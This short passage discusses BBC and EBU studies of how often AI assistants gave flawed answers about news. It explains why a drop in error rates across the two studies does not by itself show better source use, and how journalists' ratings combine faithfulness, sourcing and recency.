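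Assistants seem to have improved during 2025. ASIS International reports that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in a BBC study published in February, compared with 37% in the later study. The companies could have changed their models, search systems or instructions between the studies, so the drop doesn't show that assistants got better at using sources. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

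The journalists' ratings describe what a news reader receives, which includes more than faithfulness. A correct answer without a citation can count as a sourcing problem even if the retrieved article supports every word. An outdated answer might come from the model's memory, or it might faithfully summarize an old article. Changing a fact in the retrieved articles and checking whether the answer changes would distinguish these two cases, but an assistant's users normally can't see or control those articles.
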